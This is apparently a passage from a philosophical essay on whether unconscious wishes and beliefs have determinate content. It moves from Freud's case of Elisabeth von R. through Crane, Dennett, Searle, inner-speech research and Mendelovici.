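Freud attributed quite specific wishes to his patients, partly because he thought that some repressed wishes had once been easy to put into words. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), he sorted wishes by their origin. Some arise during the day, but the person rejects them and drives them from the preconscious (the part of the mind whose contents can readily become conscious) into the unconscious. Others have no connection with waking life and can never leave the unconscious. If a woman has told herself that she would like to marry a certain man and then pushed the thought away, an analyst who arrives at the same sentence has recovered her earlier thought. If a wish never left the unconscious, there was no earlier sentence to recover. Freud was cautious even about the rejected wishes, writing that they continue to exist in the unconscious "if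 at all".

By 1915 Freud was more confident. He wrote that unconscious ideas survive repression as "actual structures", whereas an unconscious feeling is only a beginning that repression has kept from developing. But he says in the same paper that we know the unconscious only after it has been translated into something conscious. He attributes unconscious acts to people because their conscious thoughts and actions are full of gaps, and make more sense if we insert unconscious acts between them. He compares becoming conscious of a mental process to perceiving an external object and, with Kant in mind, warns against confusing the perception with its object. But he expects the inner object to be less unknowable than the external world.

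The comparison with translation brings Freud close to Crane, since a translator can choose between several good versions of a line, none of which matches the original in every respect. But a translation has an original, and Freud differs from Crane in assuming that an unconscious idea has its content before it is interpreted. He asks whether an idea that becomes conscious is a second copy in a new place or the same idea in a new state, and either answer implies that the content was already there.

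### Elisabeth and her brother-in-law

*Studies on Hysteria* (1895), by Freud and Josef Breuer, contains one of Freud's most precise attributions of a wish. His 24-year-old patient Elisabeth von R. had suffered for more than two years from leg pains that made it hard to walk. Freud concluded that she was in love with her dead sister's husband, and that the pains had replaced a love she could not admit to herself.

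Some of the evidence in Freud's account does not depend on how he worded this conclusion. Elisabeth's pains had grown severe after a long walk with her brother-in-law. During one session, she was free of pain until she heard him arrive in the next room. She asked to stop, and her pains returned. She remembered wishing for a husband like him. Her mother told Freud that she had suspected for some time that Elisabeth was fond of her brother-in-law.

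The most precise wording of the wish comes from a memory. According to Freud, Elisabeth recalled standing at her dead sister's bedside and thinking, "Now he is free again and I can be his wife." If she had this thought, in words like these, the treatment recovered it. But our only source is Freud's report of what she remembered under his questioning, when he already suspected the answer. Freud himself added the claim that she had long been in love with her brother-in-law, and he put it to her bluntly. She protested that it was not true and that he had talked her into it.

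Wishing for a husband like her brother-in-law, thinking that she could now marry him and having long been in love with him are different things. The walk, the interrupted session and the mother's suspicion suggest that Elisabeth had strong feelings about him. They don't show whether she wanted to marry him, wanted someone like him, or envied her sister's happiness. The thought at the bedside would be better evidence, but it would not quite settle the matter, because a thought can occur to someone once without expressing a standing wish with exactly the same content.

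### What did the interpretation add?

Freud favoured the view that Elisabeth's wish already had its content and the interpretation made her aware of it. The best argument for this view is that repression is selective. Elisabeth could talk freely about nursing her father, but not about her feelings for her brother-in-law. Whatever kept these feelings out of her mind must have told them apart from other feelings. If she repressed a wish to marry him, something in her must have recognised it as that wish.

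But people can avoid an uncomfortable subject before they have identified what it is. Someone with a sore tooth chews on the other side without knowing what is wrong with it. Similarly, Elisabeth may have felt uneasy whenever she thought about her brother-in-law, and turned her mind to something else before she could work out what she wanted.

The American psychoanalyst Donnel Stern develops a theory of this kind in *Unformulated Experience* (1997). He argues that much of what people defend themselves against is experience that they have never put into a definite form. They keep it out of mind by not thinking it through, so a successful interpretation gives the experience a form rather than uncovering a finished thought. In Elisabeth's case, her pleasure in her brother-in-law's company, her envy and her guilt would all have been real, and "I want to be his wife" would be one way of formulating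 them. Stern thinks that the experience limits which formulations fit it, so Freud would still have been wrong if he had told Elisabeth that she found her brother-in-law repulsive.

This is close to what Crane says about beliefs, and even to what Freud says about unconscious feelings. Stern adds a reason for indefiniteness that Crane's examples lack, which is that a person can have a motive for not getting clearer. Elisabeth had such a motive, whereas Sally might get clearer about milk if she thought about it for an afternoon. It is hard to say how the experience limits its formulations. A patient who says "yes, that's it" may have found words that suit what she felt, or may have accepted a plausible suggestion.

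In *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), the psychoanalyst Donald Spence distinguished two kinds of truth an interpretation can have. It has narrative truth if it turns scattered material into a coherent and convincing story, and historical truth if it describes what actually happened. Spence thought analysts often mistake the first for the second. Patients have to find words for memories that are largely visual, and analysts fill in what they hear with their own assumptions, so neither can easily compare the resulting story with the original experience. But the story may still help the patient. Elisabeth's health improved, and on Spence's account this could have happened whether or not she had ever been in love with her brother-in-law.

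Spence's argument does not imply that her wish is indefinite, though. A convincing story can be historically false only if there is a fact that it gets wrong. His main point is that the past is hard to know, which anyone who believes in definite unconscious wishes can accept. Crane also describes therapy as creating a narrative of the patient's life, but he goes further and holds that recovering a person's unconscious drives can involve creation as well as discovery.

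### Could the analyst have suggested the answer?

Elisabeth's protest that Freud had talked her into it anticipates the best-known objection to psychoanalytic evidence. In 1915, Freud wrote that if analysts can act successfully on the assumption that unconscious processes exist, their success is incontestable proof of that assumption. In his introductory lectures two years later, he argued similarly that a particular interpretation will resolve a patient's conflicts only if it tallies with something real in the patient, and that inaccurate guesses will drop out as the analysis goes on.

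Adolf Grünbaum reconstructed this argument in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). It assumes that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the causes of their neurosis, and that no patient makes a lasting recovery without such insight. If both were true, lasting recoveries would be evidence for the interpretations that led to them. But some patients recover without treatment or with therapies that do not offer such insight. Grünbaum concluded that the argument fails and that analysts have no other way to rule out suggestion. A patient may agree with an interpretation because she trusts the analyst or wants to please him. Her memories and free associations are not independent evidence either, since the analyst's interest may encourage her to produce some and pass over others.

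Suggestion could even make an interpretation true, much as altering people's answers shifted their political opinions. A patient who spends months explaining her life by a wish to marry her brother-in-law might come to have that wish. She would then be right to agree with her analyst, but her agreement would not be evidence of what she had wanted before the treatment.

Freud's reply was that analysts should not rely on a patient's agreement. He wrote in 1937 that a patient's "yes" has no value unless new memories follow that complete the interpretation. He had also noticed that telling patients what they have repressed does not help at first, and usually makes them reject the idea again. According to Freud, a patient who has only heard the idea has it in two forms, as a memory of the analyst's words and as an unconscious memory of the experience, and the repression lifts only when the two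 connect. These observations suggest that patients do not believe everything they hear, but they don't show that patients who later accept an interpretation do so for good reasons. The only evidence that the two memories have connected is the changes in the patient that the connection is supposed to explain, and Grünbaum would say that the new memories may also be products of suggestion.

The philosopher James Hopkins offers a different defence of psychoanalysis, treating it as an extension of everyday psychology. Ana's sister looked for a motive that would make sense of many separate things, including the bank account and the question about rent. She did not need Ana's agreement or a controlled experiment to reach a conclusion. An analyst can reason in the same way about symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. Grünbaum objects that a similarity in theme between a wish and a symptom does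 not show that one caused the other. This is fair, but it applies to the sister's reasoning as well, and few people would conclude from it that we can never know one another's motives.

In Elisabeth's case, the best answer to Grünbaum's objection about suggestion is the evidence that is hard to attribute to Freud's influence. Her pains came back when she heard her brother-in-law's voice, before Freud had told her what he thought, and her mother had formed her own suspicion. But this evidence left open whether Elisabeth wanted this man, someone like him, or happiness like her sister's. So the part of Freud's interpretation that best withstands the objection is the least specific part.

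Researchers could test the more specific parts of an interpretation separately. An analyst could write down an interpretation before mentioning it to the patient, and colleagues could write alternatives that each changed one detail, such as whether the patient wanted a particular man or a man like him. Judges who did not know which version was the analyst's could then compare them all with recordings of the sessions up to that point. If the judges regularly chose the same version, the wish probably had something like that form before the analyst worded it. If they agreed on the theme but disagreed on the details, that would favour Stern, although the wish might have been definite and the recordings might contain too little evidence to show it.

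### One unconscious or many?

Crane thinks this mixture of discovering and imposing structure also occurs outside therapy. He hypothesizes that psychoanalysis, everyday psychology and cognitive science share a conception of the unconscious as a causal structure that theorists and therapists model with propositions. He assigns drives to a motivational system separate from the worldview, but says that many of the same things are true of both. In *Implicit cognition and unconscious mentality*, Crane and Thompson (2023) again look for a conception of the unconscious that would cover all the disciplines that study the mind.

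Colin McGinn, in *The Disunity of the Unconscious*, argues that we have several unconscious systems rather than a single unconscious. He finds three in Freud alone: memories we can recall at will, repressed material, and "archaic remnants" inherited from our ancestors. Outside psychoanalysis, he adds our knowledge of grammar, the inferences behind perception and several more controversial candidates. These systems have different subject matter and origins, and most work without information from the others. For example, we know that the sun is not moving around us, but we still see it set. McGinn compares the systems to the organs of the body. Consciousness, by contrast, is unified. If someone thinks about philosophy while looking at something red, the thought and the sight of red belong to a single experience.

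Some of what Freud says supports McGinn. Freud wrote in 1915 that the unconscious processes analysts infer are so independent of one another that they seem unconnected. According to a dictionary published by the International Psychoanalytical Association, Freud stopped treating the unconscious as a system in 1923 and partly replaced it with the id.

McGinn's list does not refute Crane, because the two discuss different kinds of unity. The heart and the lungs are separate organs, but physiologists explain both by what they do for the body. Crane could accept everything on McGinn's list and still say that in each case researchers use propositions to model a causal structure.

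But this description covers too much. A thermostat also has a causal structure, and an engineer might say that it "thinks the room is too cold". Crane would presumably exclude the thermostat by requiring that the structure really represent something. He explains how the worldview does this by saying that its function is to represent the world as it is. Freud's wishful impulses take no account of reality, so that explanation doesn't work for them. Crane needs another account of what makes drives representational, and perhaps a third for knowledge of grammar.

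McGinn's view does not support the claim that unconscious contents are indefinite either. He thinks that most kinds of conscious state can also occur unconsciously, and that the difference is whether the state is part of a unified experience. On his view, the mind could contain dozens of unconscious systems, all with perfectly definite contents.

Even if Crane is right that all three fields use propositions as models, the models may simplify much more in one field than in another. A psychologist who reports that someone's visual system has estimated a distance of three metres may be describing something quite exact. Elisabeth's visual system could have registered her brother-in-law's distance to within a few centimetres, even if there was no fact about whether she wanted to marry him.

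## Are conscious thoughts any more definite?

If Elisabeth really thought "I can be his wife" at her sister's bedside, that thought looks far more definite than anything Freud could infer from her symptoms. It would fit Crane's comparison claim that conscious thoughts have more order than unconscious states. But the claim also covers less dramatic thoughts, since in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought* Crane counts speculating, wondering, imagining and planning as conscious thoughts, along with judging.

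In the 2017 paper, Crane supports the claim by arguing that people make their beliefs more definite when they put them into words, and that conscious acts of interpretation have content without anyone having to interpret them.

### What words add

Crane says that the clearest way for part of a worldview to become a conscious judgement is for the person to say something, aloud or silently. He quotes Dennett's remark that speech replaces the fuzziness of our convictions with a "hard edge of determinacy". Majeed illustrates the idea with someone who is unsure whether he believes that the Prime Minister is clumsy. Some of what he is disposed to say fits "he is clumsy" and some fits "he isn't". Once he asks himself the question and answers it, it is clear which of the two sentences he has picked.

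A conscious thought may be no more definite than the belief it expresses. Suppose Carol, who does not distinguish between parliament and government, looks across the Thames and says to herself "this is the British Parliament". Saying the sentence doesn't teach her the difference. If the content of her thought depends on what she understands by the words, the thought is as confused as her belief. If it depends instead on the English word "Parliament", which refers to one particular institution whatever Carol has in mind, the thought is definite. But she would use the same word to express her belief, so by this reasoning the belief was already definite before she said anything.

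Putting a thought into words seems to settle more when a person's dispositions conflict. Suppose Sam stands in his son's studio and says to himself "these are good", though at his desk he would judge that they aren't. His thought in the studio is more definite than his standing opinion, because the opinion has to take in how he is disposed to judge in both places, while the thought occurs in only one.

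But Sam's thought may be more definite because it is an event. An event happens at a particular time, while a standing state includes what the person would do in circumstances that may never arise. Events can also be unconscious, as when Sam's visual system registers how far away a canvas is. Crane's main examples compare conscious events with unconscious standing states, so the thought's greater definiteness could be due to its being conscious or to its being an event.

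Crane also suggests that words running through a person's mind may carry the content of a thought but not the attitude, such as judging, hoping or desiring. A person can hope without adding "I hope" to an inner sentence. Elisabeth could have thought "I can be his wife" with longing, or in horror at having noticed the possibility. Crane thinks that the attitude is part of what the episode is like for her. If so, the words are not what makes the attitude definite.

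### Does an interpreter's thought have to be precise?

Crane's other consideration is the regress he raises against Dennett. He concludes from it that conscious acts of interpretation do not get their content by being interpreted.

Even if he is right, it follows only that the content of conscious thoughts does not come from interpretation, not that it is definite. Ali's thought that Maja is restless might be rather vague, but if it has a content of its own, it stops the regress just as well as a precise thought would. Majeed therefore takes the argument to show only that conscious thoughts *might* be determinate. Since Crane does not extend interpretationism to conscious thoughts, he can say that something makes one of two equally good interpretations of them correct, but he still has to say what it is.

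The regress argument also covers fewer thoughts than Crane needs it to. At most, it shows that acts of interpretation have content of their own. Someone who daydreams about a beach or worries about the rent is not interpreting anybody, so the regress would stop even if these thoughts got their content from interpretation.

Crane might argue instead that, since Maja's dispositions are more orderly after self-interpretation, the order came from a thought that was already orderly. But a cause need not resemble its effect. A teacher can make a crowd of children line up by blowing a whistle, even though the sound is not orderly.

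### Do people think in words?

The regress gives little support to the claim that conscious thoughts are more definite than unconscious ones, so the claim depends mostly on the point about words. Majeed argues that Crane must therefore assume that most conscious thoughts literally consist of words in a natural language. An English speaker who thinks that a friend likes sweet things would have an English sentence in mind, and a Polish speaker would have a Polish one. Fodor's language of thought might also make thoughts definite, but Crane rejects Fodor's theory. To show that conscious states in general are more definite, Crane would also have to extend the point about words to hopes, desires and imaginings.

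The main evidence that people think in words is that they seem to themselves to do so. Majeed replies that thinking may *involve* words without being *in* words. Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1958 that someone planning an after-dinner speech has to produce phrases, aloud or inwardly. That doesn't show that the planning itself is made of phrases. A "no smoking" sign can convey the same message with words or a crossed-out cigarette. Philosophers call the words or the drawing the vehicle and the message the content. Edouard Machery argued in 2005 that introspection reveals only the contents of our thoughts. He suggested that when people seem to hear themselves thinking, they are aware of images of sounds and of speech movements, and that these images are not necessarily the vehicles of their thoughts.

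Majeed adds that philosophers who compare thought to language usually mean that the two have a similar structure, and that few of them claim that thoughts contain English words. Some doubt that the claim makes sense, though he thinks they are too quick to doubt it.

Majeed accepts that Crane isn't committed to thought always being verbal, and that Crane probably sees the difference between conscious and unconscious states as one of degree. Crane has said only that we often think in words, and in the 2017 paper he adds that people can settle a matter by making a conscious judgement without explicitly asserting a sentence. But he gives no other explanation of why conscious thoughts are determinate, and if the explanation is that they are in words, it doesn't apply to judgements made without words.

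But Crane may not need words to be vehicles. Suppose Ana says to herself "I'll see a lawyer on Friday". She has settled on Friday, whether the sentence was her thought or only an image that went with it. Majeed considers a similar proposal, that words are part of a thought's content. He finds it plausible for judgements, opinions and inner speech but doubts that it covers most of our thinking. His examples are a chess player working out a strategy and an artist wondering whether to add a dab of paint, both from Gilbert Harman, and the fleeting worry that a cockroach is coming closer, from Rebecca Kukla and Mark Lance. Crane could say that these are not really thoughts, but if his only reason were that they lack words, he would be assuming what he has to show.

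Majeed's examples also count against his own view that indeterminacy in beliefs probably extends to conscious thoughts. A chess player can have an exact square in mind for her knight without naming it to herself, and the artist may be considering a spot on the canvas that no short sentence would identify, so a thought without words can be more definite than a sentence. Majeed has shown that Crane lacks a good explanation of why conscious thoughts are determinate, but he hasn't shown that they are indeterminate.

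He has a better point when he suggests that we may be modelling thoughts when we describe them as sentences, just as Crane thinks we model beliefs when we describe them with propositions. Someone who notices the cockroach might be thinking "it's coming closer", "it's going to touch me" or "get it away from me". Each captures something about the moment, and there may be no fact about which one was the thought.

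### Interrupting people at random

Psychologists have tried to find out how often people think in words. Russell Hurlburt developed a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which people carry a beeper that goes off at random as they go about their day. When they hear it, they write down whatever they were experiencing just before the beep. They collect about six moments in a day, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within 24 hours. They usually repeat this on several days, because Hurlburt thinks people have to learn how to describe their experience.

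In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used this method to describe ten moments from each of 30 students. About a quarter of the moments included inner speech. In 22 per cent, the students were thinking something without being aware of any words, images or other symbols, which Heavey and Hurlburt call unsymbolized thinking. The other common experiences were mental images, feelings and awareness of some sensory quality. A single moment could include more than one kind of experience.

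In these figures, wordless thoughts were nearly as common as inner speech. If the figures are roughly right, words cannot explain why conscious thoughts in general are definite. Inner speech should be compared with wordless thoughts rather than with all other moments, since somebody who is simply enjoying the warmth of the sun may not be thinking anything.

Some of the examples of inner speech in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) are also less definite than Elisabeth's sentence. A woman called Angela was driving when she noticed a Thai restaurant for the first time, and when the beep sounded she was saying to herself "Thai food!" Her words don't settle whether she was thinking that there was a new restaurant, that she was pleased about it or that she should go there. But Hurlburt and colleagues say that shortened sentences like this are fairly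 uncommon in inner speech.

Wordless thoughts, on the other hand, sound surprisingly precise. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe unsymbolized thinking as the experience of "an explicit, differentiated thought". In one of their examples, a woman wonders whether a friend will pick her up in his car or his pickup truck, with no words or images of either. This seems to be what Crane needs, a thought that is definite without words.

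But if only explicit, differentiated thoughts count as unsymbolized thinking, the method cannot show that wordless thoughts are usually definite, because hazy ones are excluded by definition. The woman also had to put her wondering into words before anyone could record it. If words can impose order on wordless thoughts, as Crane thinks they do on beliefs, "his car or his truck" may be more definite than what she was thinking when the beeper went off.

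Researchers also disagree about the figures. An earlier study by Eric Klinger and W. Miles Cox, which also used a pager, found inner talk in 75 per cent of reports. Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente suggested that Hurlburt's participants may mention only the most prominent part of their experience, and so leave out some inner speech. Hurlburt and colleagues think the difference is due to the earlier study's instructions, which asked people to describe what had been going through their heads, from the latest thought back to the earliest they could remember well. Someone who was not speaking inwardly at the beep could therefore report words from before it.

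Hurlburt and colleagues also think that untrained people report inner speech when there was none. They reconstruct a typical first interview, in which the participant says "I was saying to myself that…", changes this to "I was thinking that…" when the interviewer asks for details, and ends up not knowing which it was. On a questionnaire, she would probably have reported inner speech.

That is a good reason to distrust untrained reports, but training could introduce its own mistakes. A student who spends several days with interviewers who consider wordless thoughts common may learn to describe her experience in their terms. Hurlburt and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving the choice of moments to the beeper and not setting out to study inner speech in particular. They still say readers must judge for themselves how skilled and trustworthy the interviewers are.

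Some later work tests people's performance as well as collecting their reports. In 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan compared people who reported a lot of inner speech with people who reported little. Those who reported little did worse on a verbal memory test and were slower and less accurate at judging whether words rhymed. This suggests that the reports reflect a real difference between people. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepted these findings but objected that they do not show that anyone completely lacks inner speech. Hurlburt (2026) answered both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, arguing that his method aims to describe experience faithfully, not to validate a psychological measure.

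The tests don't show that people with little inner speech also have vaguer thoughts, a finding that would matter more for the comparison claim. Somebody can be slow to notice that two words rhyme and still know exactly what she thinks about emigrating.

### What it is like to think something

Another defence of the comparison claim does not rely on words. Crane says he is persuaded, though he does not argue for it, that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. On this view, there is something it is like to think about the financial crisis beyond any accompanying images or inner speech. Tye denies this, because he thinks images and other sensory experiences account for everything it is like to think.

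David Pitt argued in 2004 that the phenomenal character of a conscious thought, or what it is like to think it, makes it the thought it is. People can usually tell straight away what they are consciously thinking, without inferring it. Pitt argues that they couldn't do this unless what it is like to think one thing differed from what it is like to think any other. If he is right, a conscious thought has a definite content whenever its phenomenal character is definite.

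In *Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy*, Terence Horgan and George Graham (2012) apply the idea to Quine's example of the rabbit and its undetached parts. When a person consciously thinks "there's a rabbit", it seems obvious to her that she is thinking about a rabbit and not rabbit parts. Horgan and Graham doubt that her behaviour or her causal contact with rabbits could make a rabbit, rather than rabbit parts, the object of her thought, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. They conclude that the thought's phenomenal character does this. This would give Crane a real asymmetry, because conscious thoughts would be free of rival fit, while beliefs, which he thinks have no phenomenal character, could still be subject to it.

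The person's certainty about what she is thinking is weaker evidence than it seems, because she uses the same concept to report the thought as she used in thinking it. If it were indeterminate whether her concept of a rabbit applied to rabbits or to their parts, her report "I'm thinking about a rabbit" would be indeterminate in the same way, and she would feel just as sure of it.

Even if Horgan and Graham are right, they have excluded only an interpretation that nobody would seriously consider. Carol doesn't distinguish Parliament from the government, so what it is like for her to think about Parliament presumably doesn't distinguish them either. Phenomenal character might therefore rule out rival fit but not partial fit, where a short report fails to capture what she thinks. Most of the examples Crane uses against definite beliefs are cases of partial fit.

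In *The Linguistic Determination of Conscious Thought Contents*, Agustín Vicente and Marta Jorba (2019) reply that language, not phenomenal character, makes the contents of conscious thoughts determinate. Majeed notes that their view of thinking is similar to Crane's. It therefore has to deal with the same wordless thoughts, perhaps by showing that they involve language even though the person is not aware of any words.

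In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Adam Pautz (2013) uses imaginary cases to argue against views like Pitt's. Suppose someone had all our sensory experiences and behaved as we do, but lacked the special phenomenal character that thinking is supposed to have. She would point at rabbits, count them and expect them to run away. It seems natural to say she could think about rabbits, and if she could, thoughts don't get their content from this special character. A defender of Pitt can reply that she would only seem to be thinking, but someone not already convinced of the theory would have little reason to say so.

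Pautz suggests that conscious sensory experience provides a person's evidence, and that this evidence helps to rule out strange interpretations of her. But it would help as much with her beliefs as with her conscious thoughts, so this proposal does not make her conscious thoughts any more definite than her beliefs.

### Dennett on the contents of consciousness

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett defends his view that interpretation settles the contents of consciousness too. In one of his examples, a woman with long hair runs past you, and a moment later you are sure that she was wearing glasses. She was not; you have confused her with a woman you saw earlier who was. Perhaps you consciously saw her without glasses, and your memory of her changed almost at once. Or perhaps your brain added the glasses before you were conscious of her, so that you experienced her as wearing them.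 You would say the same thing in either case. Dennett thinks that nothing else about you, including what happens in your brain, settles which account is correct, and he concludes that there is no fact about whether you experienced her as wearing glasses.

He explains this by saying that the brain is always working on several partial descriptions of what is going on. When we are asked a question or need to act, the brain draws on whichever descriptions are available at that moment, so a slightly earlier or later question might have produced a different answer. This is close to what Crane says about beliefs whose content comes into being as we probe them.

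A realist can insist that you had one experience or the other and that nobody will ever know which, just as Omar might have a hidden degree of confidence. But while we can easily imagine a standing state that its owner doesn't know about, it is harder to believe in a fact about how the woman looked *to you* that makes no difference to anything you could notice or remember. In this respect, Dennett's case for indeterminacy is stronger for conscious experience than for belief. Still, his example depends on events within a fraction of a second, so it doesn't show that there is no fact about what Maja was thinking during several minutes of reflection.

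Dennett also has an account of speaking that applies to longer stretches of thought. He suggests that many half-formed phrases compete, and that what the speaker means becomes definite only as some of them win. He doubts that speakers usually begin with a finished message and then look for the words. He can therefore agree with Crane that words are more definite than the convictions they express, and add that the conscious thought behind the words may be no more definite than the convictions. When Maja tells her friends "I want to leave", they know which sentence she has committed herself to, whether or not she had an equally precise thought before she said it.

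## Can an unconscious state have a content if consciousness is the source of content?

Pitt, Horgan and Graham think that a conscious thought has its content because of what it is like to think it. If all content comes from conscious experience, it is hard to see how unconscious states can have any. Maja believes that her name is Maja even in dreamless sleep, when there is nothing it is like to be her. Some philosophers who trace content to consciousness say that her belief has no content while she is asleep. Others say that it gets its content from conscious thoughts, either her own or an observer's. A few think that unconscious states have qualities like those of conscious experience, except that nobody is aware of them.

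### Wanting water but not H2O

Much of the debate goes back to John Searle, who argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state has content only if it could become conscious. He starts from the fact that people think about things under some aspects and not others, as Dora's belief about Mark Twain also illustrates. A man who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O. Searle holds that a state's aspect is essential to it, so a desire for H2O would be a different desire from a desire for water. He thinks this must also be true of unconscious states if they really have content and don't just behave as if they did, like the thermostat that "thinks the room is too cold".

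Searle's next premise is that facts about the brain and behaviour do not determine the aspect. The man will reach for the same glass whether he wants water or H2O, and neither would appear in a complete record of what his neurons are doing. But while the man's desire is unconscious, Searle says, it consists only of what his neurons are doing. So it seems to have no aspect, and therefore no content. Searle avoids this conclusion by saying that the desire has its aspect because the brain state can cause a conscious thought with that aspect.

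Searle calls the result the connection principle. Elisabeth's wish could still have a content, because repression may keep it out of consciousness only in practice. But the processes by which the brain applies rules of grammar cannot become conscious even in principle, and Searle concludes that they have no content. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether processes like these count as mental. Perhaps they don't care about the word "mental", but if Searle is right, the processes do not represent anything either, and that would matter to a psychologist who says that the visual system has estimated a distance.

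The premise about the brain is hard to combine with Searle's own solution. Suppose the sleeping man would wake up wanting water and a sleeping chemist would wake up wanting H2O. Unless what each will want is a matter of chance, their brains must already differ in a way that determines it. Searle can reply that this difference will produce the aspect later but is not itself an aspect. Natsoulas (1992), in *Intentionality, consciousness, and subjectivity*, traces Searle's position to a conviction that an aspect must be "manifest" whenever a brain event has it. Someone who doesn't share this conviction can say that the sleeping man's brain state already has its aspect and that he is unaware of it. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) argues roughly this, using a theory that defines content by biological function.

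Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle never explains how consciousness gives a state its content, or why consciousness should do this rather than humidity or the time of day. They also find it unclear what "could become conscious" means. If it means only that someone could have a conscious thought with the same content, rules of grammar qualify, because linguists consciously think about them. So Searle must mean that the same state could have been conscious.

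But consciousness changes what a state does, and Fodor and Lepore think that what a state does partly determines what kind of state it is. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and how many syllables it has. On one theory, your memory of the word is active but not enough to reach consciousness, and once it becomes conscious, it has very different effects. If so, the event behind your guesses might be one that could not have been conscious.

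Searle could avoid this difficulty by requiring only that the unconscious state be able to *cause* a conscious one with the same aspect. Rules of grammar would probably fail this test, because they don't come to mind and linguists have to learn them by studying sentences. But Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that would let people introspect the processes by which they use language. If such a pill is possible, the rules pass the test. Searle would then have to say which ways of becoming conscious count, and he can't exclude all the unusual ones if he wants to include wishes that become conscious only after years of psychoanalysis.

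On Searle's account, how definite unconscious content is depends on the same question. Maja would give the same name however we woke her, so her unconscious belief gets its content from the thought she would have on waking, and is just as definite. But she might consciously want to leave when her friends ask her and want to stay when her mother does. Her unconscious state can cause both thoughts, and Searle gives no reason to prefer one. Each thought could be perfectly definite even though the unconscious state was not, as Crane's comparison claim says.

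### Music on a disc

Galen Strawson drew a more radical conclusion in *Mental Reality* (1994). He compared stored beliefs to music on a CD. There is no music on the disc, but a player can use it to produce music. Similarly, in his view, a sleeping person's brain has no content, although it can produce conscious thoughts that do.

Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, argues that Searle's account has the same consequence. On that account, a brain state has content because it is disposed to cause a conscious thought that has content. Coleman replies that a bomb with an unlit fuse is disposed to explode, but is not in any sense exploding now. Searle could choose a better comparison. A poison is poisonous even in the bottle, because of what it would do to anyone who drank it. This would justify saying that the brain state has content, but it would not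 satisfy Coleman, who wants unconscious content that is already doing something, which the poison in the bottle is not.

If Strawson is right, anyone who reports what Maja believes while she is asleep supplies all of the content. On Crane's more modest imposition claim, the report only adds order. On Strawson's view, it is also misleading to ask how definite her unconscious belief is. We could ask only how definite her later thoughts would be and how reliably she would have them.

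### Would an ideal observer say so?

Uriah Kriegel's *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) offers a way to keep unconscious content. As Mendelovici summarises it in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, his view is roughly that a person's unconscious states have the contents that an ideal observer would consciously attribute to them, using Dennett's method of making the best sense of behaviour. Unlike Dennett, Kriegel thinks that the observer's own thoughts get their content from what it is like to think them, so Crane's regress of interpreters stops at the first one. The observer is hypothetical, so nobody has to interpret the person. If Maja were alone on an island, she would still have whatever beliefs an ideal observer would attribute to her.

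Two ideal observers might disagree, though. If they knew only Lena's preferences, one could decide that she thinks all four outcomes of her job application are equally likely, and the other that she is an optimist. Like other interpretationists, Kriegel could count only the contents on which they agree, which would make this a case of rival fit. But his observers can use evidence that Dennett's cannot take at face value. Lena's conscious thoughts have content without anyone interpreting them, so if she consciously tries to imagine losing her job and finds it hard, that counts against the reading that she thinks all four outcomes are equally likely. Kriegel's theory should therefore leave fewer ties than Dennett's, at least about subjects people consciously think about.

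He could also stipulate that ideal observers never disagree, but then he would need to say what makes their shared answer correct. If something about Lena makes it correct, that fact about her seems to give her belief its content, and we no longer need the observer.

Mendelovici has a different objection. If she decides that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it does so for her and for anyone who accepts the decision, but not for other people or for cats. Similarly, she argues, an observer who attributes a belief to Lena gives it content only for the observer. Kriegel could answer that Lena's belief is not a sign for her to read, so it need not mean anything *to* her. That would not satisfy Mendelovici, who wants an account of how the world seems from Lena's point of view.

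### Ascribing beliefs to oneself

Mendelovici's alternative is that people give their unconscious beliefs content themselves. You can make a salt shaker stand for a getaway car by deciding that it does, and she thinks that only something similar could give content to a state that isn't conscious. The decision needn't be explicit. Maja believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if she would accept the idea as her own when it came to mind. The belief belongs to Maja as a whole person, much as a moral belongs to a whole story and not to one of its sentences. Mendelovici describes beliefs as fictions that make themselves true, because we come to have them by making them up.

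Mendelovici applies the same idea to conscious thoughts. Someone who thinks "John is a bachelor" may have little in mind except the words and a rough idea of what they mean. If asked what he meant, he might say an unmarried man, or on another occasion a man available for marriage. A Catholic priest fits the first description but not the second. Mendelovici thinks there may be no fact about which he meant, and calls this kind of indeterminacy "a feature, not a bug" of her theory. There may also be no fact about which attitude a person has, such as whether he believes, anticipates or fears that something will happen.

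By contrast, she considers whatever is immediately present to consciousness fully determinate. This seems to support both of Crane's claims, since people confer content on their beliefs, and consciousness is more definite than belief. But most of what we ordinarily call the content of a conscious thought is not conscious in her strict sense. The man's thought that John is a bachelor is as indeterminate between the two meanings as his standing belief. The determinate part may be only a rough idea, which does not give Crane the contrast he wants between thoughts and beliefs.

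Some of the indeterminacy comes from the wording of the theory. Contents count as a person's own if she would accept them after sufficient reflection, but Mendelovici does not specify how much is sufficient. Ana would deny today that she wants to leave her husband, but she might agree after a year of thinking about it. If so, whether she wants to leave now depends on whether a year's reflection counts or only an afternoon's. "Sufficient" is vague in the same way as "bald", so the question could have no clear answer even if all of Ana's dispositions were exact.

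Mendelovici denies that we can have beliefs we would in no sense recognise as our own. If the same is true of wishes, and no amount of honest reflection would have led Elisabeth to admit to wanting her brother-in-law, then she did not want him and may only have behaved as if she did. Mendelovici calls a pattern of behaving as if one believes something a "trait-belief", and suggests treating implicit bias, which may include Juliet's, in this way. We can describe a trait-belief by citing a proposition that the person acts as if she accepts, but the trait-belief need not represent anything. The dog barking under the tree presumably cannot consider whether the cat went up the tree and accept the idea as its own, so once it was no longer consciously thinking about the cat, it would have at most a trait-belief.

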